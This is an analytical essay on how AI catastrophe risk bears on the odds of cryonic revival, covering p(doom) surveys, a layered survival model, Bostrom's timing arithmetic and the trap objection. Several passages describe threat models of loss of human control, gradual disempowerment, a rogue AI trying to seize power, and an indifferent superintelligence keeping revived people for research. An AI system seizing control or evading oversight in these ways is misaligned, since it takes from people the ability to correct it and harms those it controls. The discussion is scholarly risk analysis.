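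Loss of human control could leave cryonic storage running as before. Hospitals and factories also use liquid nitrogen, so an AI that kept the economy going might keep the deliveries going too. Revival would then depend little on the method of preservation and mostly on whether the AI, or people acting with its permission, paid for storage and allowed revival. Such an AI might have the technology for revival within years, so a preserved person's odds could be better than under a human government with slow scientific progress, but they could also be zero if the AI had no reason to maintain the tanks.

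| Outcome | Liquid-nitrogen storage | Fixed brain in natural cold | What revival would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, Earth's matter repurposed | Lost | Lost | An AI that first copied or kept the brains |
| Extinction, buildings left standing | Thaws, unless machines refill the tanks | May last a long time | An AI that chose to do it |
| Loss of human control, storage intact | Lasts as long as the deliveries do | Lasts | Permission from whoever is in control |
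| Collapse that people survive | Thaws, unless deliveries resume in time | May last until people rebuild | A new civilisation more advanced than today's |

### Current estimates of AI catastrophe

People in the field call their personal probability of AI catastrophe "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard method for calculating it, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. Published figures are therefore opinions about somewhat different events.

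The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In its most cited question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That wording appears in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which posed the same question to 241 language models. The models' answers are not an independent check, because the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

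The researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The median was 5% in 2023. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures.

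AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. People at the most advanced AI companies were probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at these venues. It is also unclear how the other 90% would have answered. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the previous round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect disaster. If other sceptics also declined, the results would overstate how worried researchers are. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the wording of the question, from 38% to 51% in the 2023 round.

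Surveys of other groups are smaller or cover a different question. In February 2026, 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields answered a questionnaire before a summit on existential risk. People who have chosen to work on such risks would be expected to give higher figures. The published question also did not limit the cause to AI. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds.

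| Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 (Alliancy) | Catastrophe caused by AI this century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |
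| 272 AI experts, late 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | An outcome on the scale of over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The Delphi result has the least bearing on cryonics, though it looks the most alarming. A loss of $100 billion would not normally interrupt nitrogen deliveries, and even a million deaths would not end civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks forecasters' accuracy, set a much higher threshold in 2026. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, it asked about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Whether preserved people survived that would depend on what happened to the places that store them.

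Several researchers gave estimates for extinction alone in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI pursue what people intend, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton said that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

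These people know the technology well, but they are not a representative sample. Irving spoke in a series of video interviews. Its makers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts and that those with something to say were most likely to agree, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Portfolio describes a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. That is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or unemployment.

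Someone estimating the odds of revival can defend a probability of AI catastrophe anywhere from 5% to 50%, but nobody has good grounds for choosing a precise figure within that range.

### Why extinction and loss of control need separate figures

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so its answers don't show how the risk is split between them, and the split matters most to a preserved person. Suppose the summit median of 25% is right. If all of that is extinction, a preserved person's chance of revival falls to 75% of what it would otherwise be. If instead 10 points are extinction and 15 are loss of control with storage intact, and revival is half as likely under such an AI as under human control, the chance falls only to 82.5%. With a catastrophe risk of 80%, the chance falls to 20% if all of the risk is extinction and to 44% if it is split in the same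 proportions as before.

Extinction and loss of control also affect different conditions for revival. Extinction ends storage or removes everyone who might carry out a revival. Loss of control may leave storage and technology in place and change only who decides whether to revive people. Someone who lowers the probability of continued storage by the full p(doom), then lowers the probability of a decision to revive because a misaligned AI might be in charge, counts the same danger twice.

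Loss of control need not begin with a disaster at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the probability of a permanent, existential outcome E according to whether a civilisation-scale catastrophe C caused by AI also happens:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

The second term includes gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems one by one until they can't take any of them back. A cryonics provider might keep receiving liquid nitrogen deliveries and operating normally throughout, and only later find that it had no say in whether anyone was revived.

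Public warnings do not always make clear which outcome the speaker means. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Despite the headline, that is not an estimate of extinction risk, and a reader who entered it in the extinction row would be too pessimistic about storage.

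### How to build up a catastrophe estimate

A single number for p(doom) does not show where the danger comes from. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, break it into parts by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four ways, which they treat as layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
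- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability is therefore a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier layers have already failed:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

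The philosophers see a serious difficulty with each layer. AI has kept improving as companies put in more computing power, money and talent, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to overcome conflicts between people and AI over resources and over people's attempts to control it. Oversight depends on fallible people and fallible off-switches, and it has to work almost perfectly for as long as dangerous AI exists.

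If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A strong optimist who gives each layer a 90% chance gets 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%, which is 6,561 times as high. Disagreements about single layers thus multiply into much larger ones about the total. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance, and they calculate a range of roughly 24% to 81%. The 24% seems to be a mistake, because four layers with a 25% chance each give about 32%. Getting 24% would require a 30% chance for each layer.

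They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so, and think a lower figure is hard to defend. If there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus holds, for example, keeping the total risk under 5% still requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works once extremely powerful AI exists.

This is a good way to find out what a person believes, but the inputs are guesses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also divides the probability into four components, and uses rough guesses for them because nobody has collected expert estimates of each. The total also depends on the number of steps, as it does with Harris's and Kaufman's lists. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of holding would halve the total.

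How far these figures apply to cryonics depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe and over what period. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude cases in which AI holds political power but leaves people considerable personal freedom, so their range may cover fewer outcomes than the AI Impacts question. They also look ahead a few thousand years, over which small annual risks add up. With a 0.1% risk of destruction each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but a 95% chance of lasting 50. A preserved person needs civilisation to last only until revival, since a later catastrophe would shorten the new life but not prevent it.

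### The same AI brings both the hope and the danger

The four layers also reveal the main difficulty in combining AI risk with revival. If a plateau saves humanity, extremely powerful AI never arrives, and neither does the superintelligent science that many supporters are counting on. Only alignment and oversight lead to a future with both people and such an AI in it. Multiplying out the figures that Cappelen and colleagues give their imaginary forecasters shows how much this matters:

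| Forecaster | Humanity destroyed | Survives without extremely powerful AI | Survives with extremely powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 6% | 75% | 19% |
| Has most faith in alignment | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| Has most faith in a ban | 48% | 34% | 19% |
| Pessimist | 66% | 19% | 15% |

The strong optimist has the lowest p(doom), but their estimates also imply the lowest chance of a revival that depends on superintelligence. The highest chance comes from the forecaster with the most faith in alignment, who puts the risk of destruction at 22%. A person's p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to the odds of revival their views imply, unless we also know how likely they think powerful AI is.

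The pessimist gives humanity a 34% chance of surviving and extremely powerful AI an 81% chance of arriving. The chance of both is only 15%, because most of the pessimist's probability of survival comes from futures without such AI. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would give 28%.

A simple model shows when powerful AI helps a preserved person. Let a be the chance that it arrives, s the chance that humanity survives it, R the chance of revival if humanity does, and R₀ the chance of revival if such AI never arrives. If revival is impossible after a catastrophe, then

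P(revival) = a × s × R + (1 − a) × R₀

Increasing a improves the odds of revival whenever s × R is greater than R₀. If revival were ten times as likely after humanity survived powerful AI as it would be without such AI, the arrival of powerful AI would improve the odds even if humanity had only a 15% chance of surviving. If revival were only twice as likely, that chance would have to be above 50%. This comparison leaves out everyone now alive, who would face the same risk and have much more to lose.

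A higher risk of catastrophe does not always make cryonics a worse bet. A person's p(doom) can rise because they have lost confidence in alignment, which lowers s and the chance of revival. It can also rise because AI is advancing faster than they expected, which raises a and may raise the chance of revival. Randall's complaint clearly applies to supporters who have lost confidence in alignment, but those who changed their minds only about the speed of progress may have been right to keep their arrangements.

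Some routes to revival are also less closely tied to dangerous technology than others. The tie is closest for molecular nanotechnology, which Harris already feared as a weapon. Emulation might not need superintelligence, so a ban on the most dangerous AI could let that work continue. But if cryonics providers failed as often as in the earlier illustration, waiting two centuries instead of 30 years would lower the odds of revival by more than the risk of AI catastrophe would under most published estimates.

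## The case for preservation whatever AI brings

Nobody deciding about cryonics today knows what AI will bring, but some supporters argue that preservation is sensible in any case. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* gives the fullest version of this argument and is also the source of the claim that fixed brains would keep in Arctic permafrost. It discloses in its first line that Nectome liked an earlier essay by its author and hired him to write more.

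He is almost certainly Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because he works mainly for that institute, which Yudkowsky founded, and Harms had already written a long review of the company. In *Nectome*, Harms disclosed that he had bought two of the company's preservations, wanted it to succeed, and was probably biased by a lifelong enthusiasm for cryonics. None of this makes the arguments wrong, but they are likely to be the ones an advocate would select.

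The author considers four futures: utopia, apocalypse, slowdown and muddling through. Some of his arguments concern the odds of revival. Others would make signing up worthwhile without changing those odds, or even if revival never came.

### Four futures

In the utopian scenario, AI systems design better AI systems, which cure disease and ageing within a few years. Preservation would then matter most for people who die shortly before those cures arrive. The author gives the example of his 90-year-old grandmother, who might live to see such medicine, and her husband, who died too early for it. Preserved people might be revived closer to 2050 than to 2350. If the cures arrive a decade or two later than optimists expect, more people will need preserving in the meantime.

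On this argument, advanced AI raises the odds of revival by speeding up science and shortening storage. But it also lowers the chance that a given person will need preserving, and the author admits that some young people would be fine with or without it. The benefit of signing up depends on both the chance of dying before the cures arrive and the chance of revival after that. If the cures are ten years away, a 90-year-old will probably die before they arrive, but a healthy 25-year-old probably won't.

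The author concedes that preservation hardly matters if AI brings an apocalypse, because preserved people would share the fate of the living. He sees some chance that an AI would keep them as a unique record of evolved minds, or to trade with aliens, but puts little hope in it. His main answer is about the value of trying.

The slowdown could happen because the technology stalls, a financial bubble bursts, or governments agree to restrain AI. He cites nuclear weapons and human cloning as precedents for restraint, and notes that the nuclear test ban treaty has had practical effect even though the United States and China never ratified it. He argues that in such a world the usual reasons for paying for life-extending medicine also apply to preservation, and that the case is "even easier to make".

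A slowdown in AI would strengthen the need for preservation, because without a medical revolution almost everyone now alive will die within the century. It is doubtful that a slowdown would improve the odds of revival. Civilisation would be more likely to survive, but the wait would be longer and there would be no superintelligence to do the research. Harris and Kaufman estimated the odds for this situation before AI came into the discussion, and their figures differed enormously.

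The last future is a mixture. A rogue AI might try to seize power too early, fail, and leave behind a war and a ban on civilian AI. Or AI systems might win legal rights that prevent anyone from training new ones. The author expects the arguments for preservation to hold in almost all such cases. He adds that Nectome's method suits a turbulent world because fixed brains depend so little on supplies. (Clients can also leave instructions for cremation if events pass a threshold they have set.)

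Durable storage would raise the odds of revival compared with liquid nitrogen. The broader claim is weaker, because preservation could have some value in every future and still not be worth its price. To judge whether it is, a person has to weigh each future by its probability, and the essay contains no probabilities of revival.

### Better preservation helps in every future where people survive

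The strongest reason to think Nectome's service would improve the odds is that the brain quickly becomes hard to preserve once blood stops flowing, a problem that has little to do with AI. Harms explains in his review that after a few minutes at normal temperature, the cells lining the brain's smallest vessels begin to swell and block them. By 15 minutes, preservative chemicals can no longer reach most of the brain. He is 90% confident that most cryonics clients wait more than a day between legal death and cryopreservation, and he gives only a 15% chance that the typical client's brain receives enough cryoprotectant in the regions that matter most.

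Nectome's approach is to have clients die with medical assistance at a planned time, with the preservation team present. The team took 22 minutes to preserve a pig in 2021 and now takes about five. If that speed carries over to people, it improves preservation, the first step toward revival and one that no later technology can repair.

Not everyone could use the method. Oregon, where Nectome works, allows assisted dying only for people whom doctors expect to die within six months. Harms guesses that perhaps three quarters of Americans could in theory qualify near the end of their lives, if they were willing to look for pessimistic doctors. Someone who dies suddenly would get no benefit from the five-minute procedure.

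### The answer to near-certain doom

*Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* argues that if extinction is nearly certain, most things lose value, not only spending on revival. Its examples include studying, writing a novel and developing a product. The paper therefore compares preservation with other uses of the same money, such as cancer research, a bigger house or travel.

As a reply to people who keep up their pensions while dismissing cryonics as pointless, this succeeds. With c again the chance of catastrophe and r the chance of revival without one, let V be the value of the life that would follow, G the value of a pension to someone who lives to draw it, and H the value of a holiday this year. Then

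cryonics ÷ pension = (1 − c) × r × V ÷ ((1 − c) × G) = r × V ÷ G

cryonics ÷ holiday = (1 − c) × r × V ÷ H

The risk of catastrophe cancels out of the first comparison, so someone who thought cryonics a better buy than a pension before worrying about AI should still think so if the chance of catastrophe is 95%. In the second comparison, that risk cuts the relative value of cryonics to a twentieth. The reply therefore fails for two of the author's own examples, the bigger house and the travel, because they bring benefits immediately.

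He also considers whether the money would be better spent on preventing the catastrophe. He points out that cutting the risk from 95% to 92% is worth as much as cutting it from 3% to zero, and says anyone who could significantly reduce the risk for the price of a preservation should do that instead. But he thinks most people cannot buy "a serious change to the trajectory of the future" at any price.

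This is true, but it is the wrong test for a donor who cares about everyone equally, because even a minute reduction in the risk would benefit eight billion people. Suppose the chance of revival is 10% without a catastrophe and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. A preservation then saves 0.075 of a life on average. A donation that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 100 billion would save about the same. Nobody can measure whether a given donation achieves that, so the comparison is of little practical use. The original point still holds for someone who mainly wants to save themselves or their parents.

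The comparison also depends on the price. Harms reported an early offer of $20,000, which he described as a theoretical discount of 92%, implying a full price of about $250,000. Someone who would choose preservation over a car at the early price may not choose it over a house at the full price.

The author's remaining reasons concern the benefits of having signed up. He expects that people who anticipate a long life will be more patient and less reckless. Signing up sets an example to friends and helps bring the price down. It also gave him peace of mind, because part of him has never believed AI will transform the world and still expects to grow old and die in the ordinary way. Finally, he finds it beautiful to protect loved ones even when the effort may fail.

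Here he turns from the odds of revival to the other benefits of signing up. A person could get all of these benefits from a service that had no chance of reviving anyone, provided they did not know that. Peace of mind in particular depends on believing that revival is possible, so it cannot also be the reason for ignoring low odds. The appeal to beauty would support many other acts of care, including cheaper ones. These are real reasons for signing up, and some people will find them sufficient, but they do not change the probability of revival.

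Unlike the others, one reason on his list could affect the odds for everybody. He suggests that if people trusted preservation, fewer would see superintelligence as their only hope of escaping death, and there would be less need to build it quickly.

### The argument for rushing AI to save the dying

More than 60 million people die every year. If AI will soon cure most diseases, each year of delay means many deaths it could have prevented. The investor Marc Andreessen has even called deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder".

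In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out how much risk this reasoning could justify. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery. His simplest model has only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. This is global life expectancy, roughly 73, minus the median age of a little over 30, rounded down. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

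(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The threshold is high because the gain is large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for example because ageing proved intractable, the same calculation would give a threshold of 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. The model also gives the thousandth year of life the same weight as the fortieth. A person who valued 1,400 years only five times as much as 40 would have a threshold of 80%.

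Bostrom also models cases where waiting makes the launch safer. The best delay then depends on how risky a launch would be today and how fast safety research reduces that risk. It is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow. Discounting the future lengthens the best delay. For many of the values he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment.

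All of this counts only the interests of people alive now. When Nick Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and stressed that he had left out other important factors. Apparently he also wrote, in a reply in the discussion, that this was not the stance he would endorse all things considered. This did not reassure critics. Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician, read the paper as mostly favouring a rush, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström also criticises a second paper on the same grounds.

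### Preservation as an alternative to the gamble

Zeleznikow-Johnston (2026) accepts the arithmetic but disputes the figure of 40 years. A dangerous operation can be reasonable when the alternative is certain death. If dying people could instead be preserved with a fair chance of revival, the alternative would be less bad and the gamble harder to justify. Preservation would give more time to people who would otherwise die waiting, which would make it easier for everyone else to wait.

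He supports his claim that the chance is fair with surveys he ran with colleagues, in which neuroscientists gave 40% for the survival of memories and doctors gave 25% for the possibility of revival. The neuroscientists were asked only about the first step toward revival. The doctors were asked whether revival is possible, not whether anyone will maintain the storage, develop the technology and choose to use it. Both figures are therefore better read as upper limits on a preserved person's chance of revival than as estimates of it.

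Neither he nor Bostrom puts preservation into the model, and Zeleznikow-Johnston finds it odd that a paper which treats superintelligence as a "mundane" consideration should leave brain preservation out as "arcane". It is easy to add for illustration. Suppose that a person who dies after 40 years without superintelligence has a 25% chance of revival, followed by another 1,400 years. Life expectancy without superintelligence becomes

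40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years

and launching is better only if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 390. The tolerable risk of annihilation falls from about 97% to about 72%.

The 25-point fall is no accident. As long as the revived life is worth as much as the life that follows a successful launch, each percentage point of revival odds takes one point off the threshold, whatever value the person puts on those years. The result is therefore only as good as the chance of revival that goes into it:

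| Assumed chance of revival | Where the figure comes from | Highest tolerable risk of annihilation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bostrom's simple case | 97% |
| 1 in 567 | Kaufman, 2011 | 97% |
| 10% | Most common LessWrong answer, 2014 | 87% |
| 25% | Doctors surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 72% |
| 85% | Merkle | 12% |

These figures rest on different conditions, so the table shows how sensitive the threshold is and doesn't rank the forecasts. The extension also assumes that everyone it describes gets preserved, and that revival restores the whole person to a life as long and as good as the one superintelligence would have provided. It further assumes that a failed launch destroys the preserved along with the living, and that a successful one leaves nobody in need of preservation.

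The most awkward assumption is a 25% chance of revival even if nobody ever launches superintelligence. Ordinary science would then have to make revival possible, but many supporters of cryonics expect superintelligence to do most of that work.

A delay avoids this difficulty, because superintelligence still arrives in the end and can help with revival. Let x₀ be the risk of launching today, x₁ the risk of launching a year from now, d a person's chance of dying during that year, and r their chance of revival after a successful launch. Leaving aside the small value of the year itself, waiting is better for that person when

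(1 − x₁) × (1 − d + d × r) > 1 − x₀

If the launch risk is 20% today and a person's annual risk of death is a constant 2.5%, which implies an average of 40 remaining years, then without preservation a year's wait is worthwhile only if safety research lowers the launch risk to about 17.9%. With a 25% chance of revival, lowering it to 18.5% is enough, which reduces the required improvement by about a quarter.

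The difference is much greater for someone gravely ill. If they have a 20% chance of dying within the year, no improvement in safety could make waiting worthwhile without preservation, because even a perfectly safe launch would come too late one time in five. With preservation and a 25% chance of revival, waiting becomes worthwhile if the launch risk falls from 20% to below 6%. That would be an unusually large gain in safety from one year's research.

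### Few customers, uncertain odds and other motives

Hardly anyone chooses preservation. According to Harms, Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest providers, have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years, and almost certainly fewer than 50 people are preserved worldwide each year. That is fewer than one in a million deaths. The extension therefore leaves the threshold for the average person at 97%. If one dying person in ten chose preservation and each had a 25% chance of revival, the threshold would fall by 2.5 points.

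Harms blames the providers, which spend almost nothing on marketing and have avoided growth. He thinks a more ambitious company could change this, though Nectome's own start shows how hard that may be. In 2018 *MIT Technology Review* described Nectome's service as "100 percent fatal", and the MIT Media Lab cut its ties with the company a few weeks later. Better evidence might not bring in many customers either. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, people who kept putting off signing up gave cryonics better odds than those who had signed up.

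However, Zeleznikow-Johnston's argument may hold even if few people sign up for preservation. If a cheap and credible service existed, a person who turned it down would have less standing to ask everyone else to accept a risk of extinction for a cure. This applies only to people who turned it down out of indifference. Someone who declined because they thought the odds of revival were 1 in 567 could fairly say that nobody had offered them an alternative.

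He expects the odds of revival to become clearer. Decoding a memory from a preserved brain would support the central assumption, and emulating a fly, then a mouse, then perhaps a dog would show that revival by uploading is more than a hypothesis. He wants much more money spent on this research and, if it succeeds, on making the procedure cheap. But repeated failures to decode anything would give people who hope that AI will keep them alive a stronger case for developing it quickly.

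Zeleznikow-Johnston doubts that fear of death has much to do with the pace of AI. The heads of the leading companies are middle-aged, with decades of ordinary life ahead of them, and he considers money and power far more plausible motives. But he argues that saving the dying matters as a justification even if it is not the motive, because it sounds much better in public than wanting to control the most powerful technology ever built.

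Preservation could help those who want regulation by taking away part of companies' excuse for developing AI quickly, which is that sick people need cures. But it does nothing for a person living with chronic pain or blindness, or for a family that would rather have a relative cured now than revived in 2080. Companies could still cite these people as a reason for speed, and they would still have their competitive reasons.

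## The case that revival could be worse than death

One popular argument for cryonics assumes that no revival could be worse than staying dead. Supporters argue that preservation costs little and that if it fails, the person is dead, as they would have been anyway. They conclude that cryonics can never be the worse choice, whatever AI does to the chance of success.

### Ettinger's wager

Robert Ettinger, the physics instructor who first seriously proposed cryonics, made this argument in his book *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He thought the freezer more attractive than the grave because frozen people would at worst remain dead, and at best wake to a prize so large that even slim odds were worth taking. Some sceptics feared they might hate the future, and he answered that anyone who did could kill themselves or "climb back into the freezer".

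In *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Story calls this the Standard Argument and finds versions of it throughout the movement. The Cryonics Institute still promotes Ettinger's book, and the anthropologist Tiffany Romain found that a "why not?" attitude was common among cryonicists. The bioethicist David Shaw compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite. He calls the potential benefits of cryonics "virtually infinite" because technology might extend a life indefinitely.

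Story writes that preservation costs $80,000 or more, usually paid through life insurance, and may disrupt a family's mourning. Many supporters consider these drawbacks insignificant compared with the possible benefit, like a few dollars spent on a real chance of winning trillions. Story sets the drawbacks aside and assumes that revival technology has a fair chance of being developed.

In game theory terms, supporters are claiming that cryonics is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as the alternative in every case and better in at least one. The first two columns of outcomes below support this claim, but Story's objection adds the third.

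| Choice | Nobody revives the person | Revival into a good life | Revival into a very bad life with no way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | Dead | Much better off than dead | Much worse off than dead |
| No preservation | Dead | Dead | Dead |

### The trap objection

Story defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person is unable to end it. His present-day examples include people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death. He notes that, on all the major philosophical views of why death is bad, some lives are worse than dying.

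A preserved person has little control over who revives them or into what conditions. Sympathetic organisations look after preserved people today, but storage may last through great social and technological change, and nobody can guarantee that the same organisations will still be in charge when storage ends.

Story excludes some conceivable bad outcomes from this case. Simulators might be running our universe and planning to punish cryonics users with billions of years of agony, but no evidence supports this, so it should not affect anyone's decision. A botched revival that caused a few minutes of pain and confusion before a final death would be about as bad as no revival at all.

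He takes two other possibilities seriously. In the first, intelligent beings, perhaps future humans or a superintelligent AI, revive a person and keep them alive for agonising research, with no qualms about the harm. In the second, a technology company uploads the person to a virtual world that runs minds at 10,000 times normal speed, so that if it runs for 50 years, the person experiences 500,000. The person finds life there unbearably tedious, but the company profits from its residents and does not let them delete themselves.

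The evidence for these scenarios is modest. Story points out that intelligent beings sometimes harm others when it suits them, and that a revived person would be a rare source of knowledge about the past. For the virtual world scenario, he relies on respectable philosophical views that allow for mind uploading and on how technology companies behave today. None of this suggests that a trap is likely, but Story's argument doesn't depend on its probability. The claim that cryonics is never the worse choice has to hold in every case that matters, so one realistic exception is enough to refute it.

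The exception also defeats Ettinger's answer to the sceptics, which assumes that an unhappy person will be free to end their life. Even people with that freedom might not use it. *Survey*, a LessWrong thread, collected the worst plausible stories in which cryonics works. Several participants responded to each other's scenarios by saying that a revived person could still choose to die. Another member answered that many people would consider this only when life is extremely bad, and not always then, and that future societies may be much better at preventing it. Story agrees that cryonics could leave someone worse off without being trapped, if they were deeply miserable but unwilling to end their life.

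In 1967, Ettinger and a co-author, Henderson, offered a different defence, asking what parent would hesitate to save a child merely because the child might later be unhappy. *Cryonics in the Courtroom*, an article about an English judgment on a dying girl's wish to be preserved, quotes them and answers that there are important considerations on the other side, including the interests of the person herself. The comparison works well for ordinary unhappiness, but a parent knows roughly what sort of life the child is returning to and will usually be there to help. A preserved person can't count on anyone knowing what life they will return to or being there to help them.

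### From "not risk-free" to "a bad bet"

Cryonics could still be a good bet even if the "nothing to lose" argument fails. People take many risks that could leave them worse off, such as having surgery, because the likely benefits are large enough. Story accepts that cryonics might be such a risk, but he thinks its supporters first need to argue that traps are unlikely. He also thinks it may not be possible to settle the question at present.

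Two years earlier, Story (2022) had gone further. *Cryonics: The Trap Objection* called declining preservation "arguably the safer and better option", a claim the later article leaves out. It compared the choice to a bet with an unknown chance of winning an unknown sum and an unknown chance of losing one. Declining is certainly safer, but it is better only for someone who dislikes risk or has reason to expect the losses to outweigh the gains. Not knowing how likely or how large either would be is not such a reason.

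Ettinger's and Shaw's reasoning relies on a small chance of a vast benefit. Supporters who accept it should also give weight to a small chance of 500,000 years of misery, so it would be inconsistent for them to dismiss the risk of a trap as too small to matter, even though it may be. Story notes that this resembles a common objection to Pascal's wager, that believing in God for selfish reasons might be what sends a person to hell.

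How likely a trap is depends on his two conditions:

P(trap, given revival) = P(life is permanently not worth living, given revival) × P(no way out, given such a life)

The 2022 essay gives four examples that affect these factors in different ways. In one, preservation has damaged the brain, and medicine keeps the person alive for centuries with severe dementia. In another, the person cannot adjust to an unfamiliar society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban. The other two are early versions of the research subject and the virtual world, with minds running at 1,000 times normal speed.

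Revived people could have brain damage or fail to adjust even if nobody is cruel to them. These harms are therefore not ruled out by the common reply that a society advanced enough to revive people would be too decent to mistreat them. Story answers that we can't be sure of this decency and that good intentions may not be enough. For example, a ban on suicide in a virtual world might be sensible for nearly everyone but disastrous for a few people from the distant past.

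Another reason LessWrong members have given for thinking bad revivals unlikely is that storage needs steady care. A society at war or in collapse would let the tanks run dry, so anyone who wakes probably wakes in a society that functions. This rules out many dystopias, but not a stable and cruel regime or an indifferent AI. The argument is also less reassuring for people whose brains are chemically fixed, because those brains are durable enough to survive a collapse and end up with people who would treat them worse.

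Societies with better technology have usually been better places for humans to live, which is some reason to expect revival to go well. Factory farming is a large exception for animals, though, and a person revived by a superintelligence that did not care about humans might be closer to the animals' position. Preserved people could also be revived first by a society that only wanted information from them, since a kind society might wait until it could repair a damaged brain properly.

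### The transformative experience objection

Story's other argument would apply even if nobody ever fell into a trap. It relies on the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which teaches someone what a kind of life is like and also changes what they want. Having a first child is the standard example. Prospective parents do not know in enough detail what parenthood is like. Their current wishes, such as to travel the world, are also a poor guide to the decision, because they may care about other things once the child arrives.

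Waking in the distant future would probably transform both what a person knows and the standards they judge life by. Someone alive in 400 BCE could not confidently judge whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be, because they would not know what it is like or how living here would change their standards. Story concludes that nobody can straightforwardly count revival as a benefit, whether they call cryonics a sure thing or a good gamble. He does not predict that a revived person would be unhappy. Someone could still rationally choose cryonics to find out what the future is like, and ethnographic research suggests that many cryonicists want to do so.

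This is a weaker reason for caution than the trap objection. A 30-year-old who has an operation to reach 80 also cannot know what old age will be like or what they will care about by then, but nobody thinks this makes the operation's value impossible to judge. If superintelligence arrives soon, living people will go through the same upheaval without being preserved, though they will have the advantage of adjusting gradually, among people they know.

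Whether a person would enjoy the arts or friendships of another age depends a great deal on who they become, but constant agony would be bad for them under almost any set of preferences. So the objection weakens confidence in the benefits of revival more than confidence in the harm of the worst traps.

### Who controls a revived person

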